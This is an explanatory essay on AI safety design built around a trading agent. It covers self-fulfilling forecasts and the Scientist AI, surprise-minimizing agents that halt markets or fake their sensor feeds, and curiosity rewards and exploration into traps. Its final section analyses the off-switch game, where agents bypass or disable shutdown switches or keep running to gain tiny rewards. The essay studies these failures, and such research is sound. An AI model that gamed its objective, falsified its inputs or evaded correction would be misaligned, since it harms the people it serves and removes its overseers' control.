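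Under LawZero's rule of consequence invariance, training may not reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what happens after it releases an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger this rule addresses with a footballer who plays for Brazil, is asked to predict Brazil's result, predicts a defeat and then deliberately loses. If training never rewarded the player for what happened after the prediction, it would give the player no reason to lose on purpose.

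Besides restricting the loss function, the rule forbids developers from choosing among saved versions of the Predictor by how well each one's forecasts did after release, so it would rule out the contest between ten bank forecasters. Developers may still add the outcomes of earlier forecasts to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary observations. At the bank, that resembles the retraining that leads to 75%.

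The Predictor still has to account for the effects of its own forecasts, or it would be wrong whenever people react to them. In March 2026, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, described how to do this with counterfactual questions. Instead of asking the Predictor for the chance of a run, its developers would ask what the chance would be if it were to answer q, for several values of q. At the bank with the stronger reaction, the correct replies would be:

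| If the published forecast were | The chance of a run would be |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 25% | 45% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |

Each question fixes the published forecast in advance, so the Predictor can't gain anything by changing it. A separate program, which people can inspect, then looks for a forecast that matches its own row and publishes 75%. Bengio and colleagues write the condition as

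q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where Q is the Predictor's probability for statement y in context x, Q̃ is the published forecast, and do(·) means setting a quantity from outside rather than observing it. This is the fixed point of 1954 again, but the search for it takes place outside the Predictor. If no such forecast exists, the program can publish the one that comes closest, or publish nothing.

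Fornasiere and colleagues drew on a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle gets a score only when a random event hides its answer from everyone before the outcome is known. It has no reason to steer the outcome, because the answers it is scored on affect nobody. But it learns to predict a world in which nobody reads its forecasts. If the chance of a run is 30% when nobody sees a forecast, the oracle would answer 30%, and publishing that answer would raise the chance to 48% at the bank with the stronger reaction. LawZero's design is meant to avoid this error by asking questions that include the effect of publication.

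### Objections to the Scientist AI

Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering the counterfactual questions accurately remains an open problem. Only one forecast about a particular bank in a particular month is ever published, so nobody observes the other rows of the table. The Predictor has to infer them from other cases, as an economist infers the effect of an untried policy.

Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data. This should teach the Predictor what the do(·) notation means, but reactions learned from small experiments may not predict how frightened depositors behave. They also require that every future event follow a causal rule that already governed some past event. These rules must stay fixed, even if the Predictor revises its estimate of them. A market whose rules drift meets this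 requirement only if a fixed rule governs the drift and its effects already appear in the data.

The Predictor must also be able to represent some correct model of the world. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that its models can be computer programs of any length. Solomonoff's predictor relies on a similar assumption, and both it and the ideal Scientist AI can only be approximated. The safety guarantee depends on what the data support rather than on the truth, so it doesn't cover a hazard that the data give no reason to expect.

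Some critics might worry that a capable enough predictor would acquire goals anyway, either by chance or because goals are useful for almost any task. Bengio and colleagues reply that causing serious harm on purpose takes many coordinated errors, which are rare among possible predictors, and that training has no signal that would favor them. They prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R,

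where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in 1,000. They argue that both numbers are small but haven't measured either for a real system. The argument is also about harms that require many errors or very large ones. A bank run may need only one forecast, and an honest mistake by the Predictor is outside the guarantee altogether.

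Even a Predictor with no goals can cause harm by publishing an accurate forecast. If the chance of a run is 30% without a forecast, publishing the self-consistent forecast of 75% raises the chance to 75%. LawZero proposes a guardrail: before releasing a forecast, the system estimates the probability of specified harms with and without the release, and withholds the forecast if the odds rise by more than a set amount. Here the odds of a run would rise sevenfold, from 3:7 to 3:1, so a cautious threshold would block the forecast. The public would then get no forecast from the system in the cases where its forecasts have the most influence.

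Sometimes more than one forecast is self-consistent. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 10% if the forecast is below 50%, and 90% otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be exactly right if issued, with the same expected loss of 0.09, so we can't use accuracy to choose the one that makes a run less likely. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by picking the most uncertain forecast, but these two are equally uncertain. Bengio and colleagues would let the outside program choose the safer one under explicit rules. That seems better for a bank, but it requires someone to decide which outcome the system should favor.

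LawZero's rule about training may also be hard to maintain outside the laboratory. If customers move to whichever forecaster has the best track record, competition selects forecasters much as population-based training selected learners. Even if every developer followed the rule exactly, the surviving forecasters could still be those whose errors happened to make the world easier to predict. To avoid this, developers would have to persuade customers to judge forecasters by something other than their track records, such as whether each forecast matched the chance of the outcome after publication.

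The Scientist AI is still under development. Bengio and colleagues say what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm for it. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether their guarantee holds when several Predictors interact. If every large fund in a market had one, each Predictor would need to forecast how the others would respond to its forecast, while the others were doing the same.

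## What does an agent do when it is rewarded for removing uncertainty?

An agent rewarded for removing uncertainty can earn the reward by learning about the world, but it can also make the world simpler or cut itself off from it, and either may be easier. Designers can block these shortcuts by rewarding learning itself, but then the agent may waste its time on noise or ruin itself by trying something dangerous to see what happens.

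### Making the world simpler

Suppose a trading agent in the two-regime market pays a penalty for each bit of entropy in its forecast of whether tomorrow's price move will be small or large. Even if it knows today's regime, it can't get the entropy below 0.286 bits while the market is open. Now suppose the agent can halt trading, as an exchange can. The price doesn't move during a halt, so the entropy falls to zero. If the penalty is $10,000 a bit, the agent will halt trading whenever it expects to make less than $2,860 the next day.

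Once the market is closed, the agent has a growing reason to keep it closed. News and traders' debts keep changing during the halt, so the regime can switch without the agent seeing it. After 20 days, the chance that the market would reopen in the regime it closed in is about 56%. The agent's forecast for the first day back would have an entropy of 0.99 bits, so reopening would cost it about $9,900 that day.

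Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a similar puzzle, the dark-room problem. It began as an objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things act to minimize surprise. Nothing surprising happens in a dark, quiet room, so critics asked why animals don't find one and stay there.

Defenders of the theory answer that an animal doesn't expect to sit in the dark. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent whose model of the world has an optimism bias, which gives a higher probability to the sensations the agent prefers. The agent then minimizes surprise by seeking out those sensations.

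Suppose an animal's model gives a 90% chance of eating on any day. Its surprise is then 0.15 bits on a day with food and 3.32 bits on a day without. In the dark room, the animal is surprised by 3.32 bits every day. If it goes out and finds food on 80% of days, its average surprise is 0.79 bits, so it leaves the room.

The answer works only if experience can't change the preference. Suppose the animal learned as an ordinary forecaster does, and its starting belief counted as ten remembered days, nine of them with food. After 90 days in the dark without food, it would remember food on only 9 days out of 100, and another day without food would barely surprise it (0.14 bits). Da Costa and colleagues explain an organism's preferences by its survival, since living things persist only if they keep their sensations within a hospitable range. A machine has no such history, so its designer has to choose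 its preferences, which give it a second goal besides removing uncertainty.

A designer could do this for the trading agent by fixing the probability that the market is open at 99%. The agent's penalty would then be 6.64 bits on a halted day and about 0.30 bits on an open one, so it would keep the market open. But it might still buy so much of the stock that the price barely moved. The designer would need to foresee that shortcut too.

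### Agents that learned skills by avoiding surprise

Minimizing surprise can also produce useful behavior. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only goal was to avoid surprise. During each episode, such as one game, the agent keeps a statistical model of the situations it has met so far. Its reward for reaching a new situation s is

r = log p(s),

where p(s) is the probability the model gave to s beforehand. The agent then adds s to the model. It can earn more by returning to familiar situations, or by reaching a situation that it can keep stable for a long time.

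In the block-stacking game Tetris, this agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, doing as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Berseth and colleagues also rewarded agents for novelty, and those agents got worse at the games over time. They built ever more varied piles of blocks in Tetris and made the robot jump off the cliff and the pedestal.

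The surprise-minimizing agent could also accept some surprise now to avoid more later. To escape enemies in a maze, it had to reach a safe room by searching for doors whose positions changed every time. It didn't explore enough to find the room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places.

Berseth and colleagues attribute these successes to unstable environments, where disruptive events happen whatever the agent does. In Tetris, for example, blocks keep falling, so the board fills up unless the agent plays well. To measure instability, they compared the entropy of the situations reached by a surprise-minimizer, a novelty-seeker and a random agent. In Tetris, the surprise-minimizer's entropy was 11.9 units below the random agent's, while the novelty-seeker's was only 1.5 units above it. In Berzerk, a maze game, the surprise-minimizer's entropy was only 2.9 units below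 the random agent's, while the novelty-seeker's was 17.2 above it. Random play in Berzerk is already fairly predictable, so avoiding surprise takes little skill. They expected their method to do poorly on most games of this kind, and noted that it may find a trivial solution in a static environment.

A market is unstable too, so an agent that could only choose its own small trades might learn to hedge and to avoid heavy borrowing. If it could halt trading, it might do that instead. The Tetris agent had to learn to play because it had no pause button. To get the benefits of surprise minimization, a designer therefore has to remove every action that works like a pause button, and a powerful agent may have many of them.

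Berseth and colleagues also found a way to give the agent preferences like those in the free-energy theory. When they loaded its model with a picture of a Tetris board in a checkerboard pattern, the agent tried to build that pattern because the model now treated it as familiar.

### Altering the sensors

An agent that can change what it sees can avoid surprise without changing the market. Berseth and colleagues point out that their agent's behavior depends strongly on which observations it receives, and suggest that designers could set tasks by choosing those observations. An agent that controlled its own observations could avoid those tasks.

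In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving idealized agents a "delusion box" that lets them replace their observations with anything they like. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations would use the box to make them all the same, and so easy to predict. A reward-maximizer would use it to show itself the highest reward. A knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box, because it would learn nothing from observations it had chosen itself.

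The trading agent could do the same by replacing its price feed with a constant. Suppose each day's price move normally reveals the regime, and the agent knows the regime at the start. The table shows its uncertainty, in bits, after 20 days of each of three actions.

| Action | Uncertainty about the next price reading | Uncertainty about the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the market | 0.286 | 0.286 |
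| Halt trading | 0 | 0.99 |
| Replace the price feed | 0 | 0.99 |

A designer can therefore remove the reward for a fake feed by scoring the agent's uncertainty about the regime instead of about its readings. But this works only if the agent's model accounts for the feed being fake. If the model treats a constant price as evidence of a calm market, the agent will become almost certain the market is calm, and its score will improve.

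### Getting stuck on noise

Rewarding information gain would avoid both the halted market and the fake feed, since the agent learns nothing from either. But calculating information gain requires a belief over all the agent's hypotheses about the world, which takes a lot of computation when the observations are images. Many researchers have instead rewarded the agent when its predictions are wrong, which takes less computation. They reason that a large error marks something the agent has yet to learn.

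Some prediction errors never shrink, however, so an agent rewarded for error can get stuck in front of a television that shows random static, like the surprise-seeking agents in the section on eliminating uncertainty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is always on from one that the agent switches on by pressing a button. In a market, a curious trading agent might fixate on a rarely traded stock whose price jumps at random, and its own orders could cause the jumps.

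Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991, suggested a remedy the same year, which was to reward the agent for improving its predictions. The agent can't get better at predicting static, so it should get no reward for watching it. Improvement is hard to measure, though, because a single error can be large or small by chance.

Hou and colleagues handle this by training a second network to estimate how large the agent's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

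r = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now).

Assuming the noise follows a bell curve and is independent across observations, they proved that this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They also proved that the second network is necessary. If the agent compared its current error with one earlier model's error instead of an average, the reward could be negative even when the agent had learned something.

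In a three-room virtual maze with 2,176 places, the agent reached about 1,348 on average across three noise conditions, 7.6% more than the next-best method. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which most curious agents fail to score, it made progress within 20 million steps, while an established method took 50 million.

The method's main advantage is that noise affects it little. In a task where the agent drives a car in a valley, Hou and colleagues measured the share of position and speed combinations each agent explored. Their agent covered 76.5% without noise and 67.0% with it. An agent rewarded for disagreement among several models fell from 91.2% to 61.0%, and another curiosity method fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. The new method ranked first of the seven with noise but only fifth without it.

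Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, reward the agent for the difference between its current prediction error and the error that would remain after all possible learning. A second network, the critic, estimates this remaining error. They argue that the critic's task is easier than the main model's, because the critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict, not what will happen next.

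The test of this idea used a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell on the left shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell on the right shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy right side and takes 35,000 steps. The table shows its average error on the learnable left side after those steps.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 2.35 |
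| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Reduction in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Visiting cells it has rarely visited | 5.59 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

Three of the standard curiosity rewards did worse than no reward. Random movement does well on this grid because there are no obstacles, so the agent soon wanders into the learnable half. The agent with the critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in that half, compared with 43% for the random agent. The critic's estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps.

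### When the learnable part keeps changing

Both teams added noise to their environments but kept the learnable rules fixed. In a market whose rules change, the two rewards could behave quite differently.

Suppose an agent has learned one part of the market well, so its error there is 1 and it expects that error to continue. Then the rules change and the error jumps to 4. Under the reward of Hou and colleagues, the agent gets log 1 − log 4, or about −1.4, which penalizes it for looking at the part of the market it most needs to relearn. If it keeps looking, its error will start to fall and the reward will turn positive, but a penalized agent may go elsewhere first. Under Bhaskara and Wang's reward, the agent gets about 4 − 1 = 3, which draws its attention to the change.

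Steady drift would defeat both rewards. In the section on accuracy, an agent tracking a drifting quantity couldn't get its error below about 0.15. At that level its predictions stop improving, so the first reward falls to zero. The critic learns to expect an error of 0.15, so the second reward falls to zero too. Bhaskara and Wang note that the critic's estimate includes any error this particular model can't remove, and they see this as an advantage because the agent doesn't waste effort. But in a drifting market, the agent would stop watching something it has to keep watching. While it was away for 100 days, the quantity could move by another 0.1. The agent would then have something to learn again, so it might return in bursts.

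Part of the Montezuma's Revenge result is encouraging. The agent's curiosity reward had been fading but jumped when the agent entered an area it had never seen, so a faded reward can recover. The area's rules were fixed, though, and nobody has yet shown that the method detects rule changes in a familiar place.

### Trying everything

An agent that ignores noise still has to find out what its actions do, and some actions lead to traps, states it can't recover from. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and action β leads to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence. Whichever action it picks, in one of the two worlds it will forever get one unit less reward per step than an agent that knew which world it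 was in.

No agent can therefore do nearly as well as an informed one in every world. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proposed a weaker standard that judges an agent only by what is possible from its current position. Let V be the agent's expected future reward, scaled to run from 0 to 1, with distant rewards counting for less. Let V* be the highest V that any policy could achieve from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V* − V shrinks to zero in every environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero in every environment.

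An agent in a trap meets this standard because every action there is equally bad, so whatever it does is the best it can do. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this and thought it was probably unavoidable.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, it will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They proved a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

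The theorem needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, that nothing the agent can do in its actual environment makes V approach 1. The agent may get the maximum reward on infinitely many days, but not on nearly all the days it cares about. If V were already approaching 1, the agent would have no reason to look for anything better. Promising an agent the maximum reward forever could get around the theorem, but they point out that this would basically freeze the agent's behavior.

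The proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose a trading agent can borrow heavily and bet everything it has on a calm market staying calm overnight. Each time, it has a 5% chance of going bankrupt.

1. Suppose the agent places this bet only n times, although it has infinitely many opportunities.
2. Imagine a second market that is identical to the real one until somebody places the bet for the (n + 1)th time. From then on, it pays the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this market if it could simulate the real one, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too.
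3. The agent never places the (n + 1)th bet, so it sees exactly the same events in both markets and behaves the same way.
4. In the second market, the agent could always reach V = 1 by placing one more bet. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual V stays below 1, so the gap never shrinks to zero. This contradicts the agent's optimality.
5. The agent must therefore place the bet infinitely often. Its chance of surviving is 60% after 10 bets, 8% after 50 and 0.6% after 100, and it falls toward zero.

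One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never settle the question, but he thought it unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

### What "incapacitated" means

The theorem covers any event, including the agent's destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never has a recognizable opportunity to bring it about with more than some fixed probability.

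Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They compare this with mental hospitals, where staff know that a patient can use even a pen for self-harm. Someone who can't reach any means of self-harm has lost most ordinary freedoms. The term fits only agents that act in the wider world, since a chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. A trading agent that can't go bankrupt has probably lost its access to the market.

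Because the event can be anything, the theorem also covers harm to other people. If the agent can halt the exchange, it will eventually either do so or lose the ability.

Leike had already noted that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure. He summed this up in words suggested by Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." The proof by Cohen and colleagues makes this precise and extends it to events of every kind.

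Three known designs illustrate the problem because they try everything, even if the No Heaven assumption is false. Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, according to how likely the agent thinks it is, and acts for a while as if it were true. BayesExp and Inq explore in bursts when they expect to gain enough information, using the knowledge-seeking rule described in the section on eliminating uncertainty. Because a trapped agent learns little, that rule steers an agent away from traps, but only those it has identified.

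Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the first of these agents learns to act well in a very wide range of environments. They also proved that its average loss per step shrinks to zero if it can recover from its mistakes and the loss from recovering shrinks over time. They call an assumption of this kind unavoidable. It might hold for a fund that loses half its money, but not for one that goes bankrupt.

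### An agent that stops exploring

An agent can avoid this by deciding that some questions aren't worth answering. Cohen and colleagues give an example that we can restate as a choice between two trading strategies. The familiar one pays 0.5 every day. The new one has a 50% chance of never paying. Otherwise, it pays nothing until some unknown day and 1 a day after that. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per day.

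At the start, there is a 25% chance that the new strategy already gives a reward. Trying it once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should try it. If it tries again on day 100 and gets no reward, the chance that the strategy never gives one rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should give up, and it will never find out if the strategy starts giving rewards on day 150.

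This is how AIXI, the theoretical reward-maximizer from the section on eliminating uncertainty, can behave. It isn't asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues find its caution reasonable. But an agent that explores too little may never correct a mistaken starting belief. Leike shows that with an unlucky starting belief, AIXI could predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly throughout its lifetime, which is worse than guessing at random. A designer therefore has to choose between an agent that risks ruin by exploring and one that may never correct its mistakes, unless the agent can learn from somebody else.

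### Handing exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. At each step it either takes the action it expects to earn the most reward or lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose. The more information it expects to gain by following the mentor, the more likely it is to defer.

Two results have been proved about Mentee: the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero over time, and its expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. The first result holds because the agent's starting belief has finite entropy, which limits how much it can learn from the mentor. Once it has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it predicts the results of the mentor's actions accurately, so it would notice if its own plan were worse.

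Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that fell into one got a reward of −30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three other agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on only about 6.7% of its steps.

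Cohen and colleagues state limits to the guarantee. It covers only exploration, so Mentee can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly believes the path is safe. The mentor must also avoid disaster, which it did in the test because it knew every trap. A trader who has learned to avoid the traps of a calm market may not recognize those of a turbulent one, and in a regime that nobody has experienced, there may be no qualified mentor.

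A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognize danger in time, because it interferes less with a successful agent. But a mentor may avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognize the danger when the agent attempts them. Mentee avoids this problem during exploration because it copies the mentor's actions and doesn't rely on the mentor to recognize danger.

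### Do the theorems apply to real agents?

The theorem is limited because it concerns infinite time. Asymptotic optimality ignores any finite number of steps, and Leike notes that an agent can be arbitrarily lazy in the meantime. An agent that placed the bankrupting bet once every million years could still satisfy the definition, so the theorem doesn't establish when the agent will be destroyed.

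But an agent that explores often enough to be useful may not survive long. Suppose the trading agent places its all-or-nothing bet on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling the interval each time. In its first trading year of 250 days, it places eight bets and has a 34% chance of going bankrupt. After 40 years it has placed only 14 bets, and the chance has risen to 51%. If it tries ten different all-or-nothing bets on the same schedule, its chance of going bankrupt in the first year is about 98%. The grid test also supports this concern, since its exploring agents were trapped within a short simulation.

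Another objection is that no real agent meets the theorem's conditions. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no program that always acts the same way in the same circumstances can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The proof resembles the market that does the opposite of what a predictor forecasts, because an environment can reward only actions the agent's program would not choose. It leaves open whether a program that also uses randomness could succeed.

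The theorem also assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable world in advance. A human trader knows without going bankrupt that bankruptcy ends a career, and doesn't take seriously the idea that the hundredth reckless bet will bring permanent riches. An agent with similar background knowledge could rule out such worlds too. It would then lose its guarantee of success in every world, along with its reason to try everything. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents make the surroundings safe enough to explore, so that a child can break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to recognize which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

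Agents built on large language models already have much of this background knowledge, and they don't explore in the way the theorem describes. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that these agents explore by sampling varied outputs from a fixed model. They may collect new observations in their context, but they don't choose actions in order to learn from them. Such an agent is unlikely to sit in front of a noisy television, because it has no curiosity reward.

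Amayuelas and colleagues want researchers to build agents that are curious in the stricter sense. Such an agent would predict how its environment responds, improve its predictions, choose actions that it expects to improve them further, and keep what it has learned. In their example, an agent investigating a new material predicts the results of several possible experiments and runs the most informative one. If the agent didn't know whether the material would explode when heated, that rule could lead it to heat the material to find out.

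## What happens to human oversight when an agent treats its objective as complete?

An agent that is certain of its objective gains nothing by letting people stop or correct it, and it expects to do worse by that objective whenever they might stop it by mistake. An agent that treats its instructions as evidence of what people want can have a reason to accept correction. But that reason is easily weakened, and several of the things that weaken it are common in markets.

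### Uncertainty about the world and about people's wishes

Suppose a trading agent considers the market equally likely to be calm or turbulent, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. It also puts the chance that its owner is happy to take risks at 60%, and the chance that the owner needs the money next year at 40%, which is another 0.97 bits. If the two questions are independent, the agent's belief has an entropy of 1.97 bits.

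An agent told to "eliminate uncertainty" across all its beliefs is rewarded almost as much for becoming certain about its owner as for identifying the market regime. Its beliefs about the owner don't have to be correct, because entropy measures only confidence. The designer probably wants the agent to be as sure about the market as the evidence allows but open to correction about the owner, which requires scoring the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

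Separating people's beliefs from their tastes can be hard because the same choices reveal both. An owner who refuses to sell a stock might expect its price to rise or might simply dislike selling. In the standard theory of choice, a person values an act as a POMDP agent does, by averaging over the possible states, so the value combines beliefs with tastes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that this theory assumes tastes don't depend on the state. Their method avoids the assumption by learning the combined value directly from a person's choices, so it doesn't separate belief from taste.

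### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyzed an agent that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is a risky trade, worth +10 if the owner is happy to take risks and −20 if the owner needs the money. The owner knows which is true. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the second.

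- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to the owner is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner stops the trade if it is a bad one.

The agent therefore leaves the off switch alone, even though nobody has programmed it to be obedient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting regardless or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage is the smaller of the expected gain it would give up by switching itself off (6) and the expected loss it would risk by acting regardless (8).

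The result depends on the owner's decision carrying information. If the owner decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth −1, so the agent would do better to switch itself off. The table shows how much error the agent will tolerate from an owner who knows the answer but sometimes presses the wrong button, whether the trade is good or bad.

| Agent's confidence that the trade is worth +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to an owner who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops being best |
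|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The agent in the last row gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect owner. If the owner errs 1% of the time, deferring is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 10, so the agent bypasses the off switch. Sometimes we want an agent not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

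But an agent can know exactly what its owner wants and still lack a fact that the owner has, such as that the stock's issuer is about to go bankrupt. The agent in the last row doesn't allow for this. It treats its model as informationally closed, meaning it assumes that nothing the owner does could improve its estimate of what the trade is worth.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and reduced its usefulness more when it had more options.

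### An agent that never finishes checking

An agent that is certain about its goal may still be uncertain whether it has reached it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI told to make a million paperclips. After making them, the AI should still give some tiny probability to having miscounted, so it keeps counting and inspecting them. It might build ever more computers to look for mistakes, and its goal gives it no reason to leave those resources for anyone else.

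A trading agent could do the same if its score were the probability that it has learned the market's rules. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance of being wrong, and each audit of its model cuts that chance by nine tenths. The first three audits raise its score by 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so it keeps auditing. If its supervisor tries to switch it off after the third audit, it can gain up to 0.0001 by staying on, and nothing in its objective weighs against that. An agent told to understand the market completely would have even less reason to stop, since by Brunnermeier's definition no test can prove that a model understands a question.

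A designer could ask for 99% confidence instead of certainty, and then one audit would be enough. But as Bostrom pointed out, such a goal doesn't rule out extravagant plans. Seizing the exchange's computers to run a billion audits would also bring the agent above 99%, so the objective doesn't favor the single audit.

Penalizing the agent for its effort works better. With a penalty of 0.001 per audit, it would stop after two, because the third gains only 0.0009. However, the agent will limit only the kinds of effort that the designer penalizes. If the penalty covers computing time but not test orders, the agent might flood the market with test orders. Limits on effort are still one of the more promising design choices, and a later section covers them further.

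### When the agent is wrong about people

The off-switch game assumes that the agent has the right range of possibilities in mind. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen if a programming error breaks this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

We can restate his example as a choice between two trades. The safe trade is worth 1 to the owner. The risky trade is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the owner knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the agent thinks the risky trade is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty agent prefers the risky trade in both cases, so nothing the owner tells it changes its choice. It makes the −50 trade in 5% of all cases, which costs the owner 2.5 when averaged over all cases. This is more than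 the owner can gain on average from the other cases.

An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent expects to lose at least 2 by shutting down. Carey then considered several repairs:

- If engineers build the agent so that it must shut down on command, the owner can always ask for the safe trade and shut the agent down if it starts the risky one. This earns 0.9 on average. But if the agent can find a route that avoids the switch, the faulty version will take it.
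- If the agent gets a large reward for shutting down, it obeys, but the correct version shuts down too, and the owner earns nothing.
- If shutting down earns the agent exactly what it would have earned by continuing, it has no strong reason to avoid the switch. But a slight benefit from avoiding it, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else, is enough to bring the problem back.

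Carey concluded that an agent's uncertainty could replace a working off switch only if it covered everything that could possibly matter. The agent would no longer need to know what people want, but it would still need a complete list of what they might want. An economist's list of possible events has the same weakness, because it also has to be complete.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) showed that deference can fail even without a programming error. In the paper's example, an AI assistant is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice is perfectly reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, the assistant does better on average by booking without asking.

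People do mislead others and themselves about their wishes. Neth adds that an agent can value Alice's answer without obeying it, since it might listen to her refusal, decide that she is probably mistaken, and book anyway. Whether this is reasonable depends on the agent's starting belief about her. The off-switch game was attractive because nobody had to write down the right objective, but now somebody has to write down the right starting belief, which is presumably just as hard.

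### When the agent has learned all it can

Each time the agent sees its owner make a decision, it learns something about what the owner wants. This moves it down a row in the table above, so it tolerates less error from the owner. If it can learn enough, it reaches the bottom row, where it has no reason to defer.

An agent that foresees this might not defer in the meantime, a possibility that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised. In the original trade, suppose the owner presses the wrong button 5% of the time, so deferring is worth 5.3. The agent could instead disable the switch, study the owner's bank records until it knows whether the owner needs the money, and then decide. If its study is reliable, this is worth 6. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as dependent on the agent's other sources of information.

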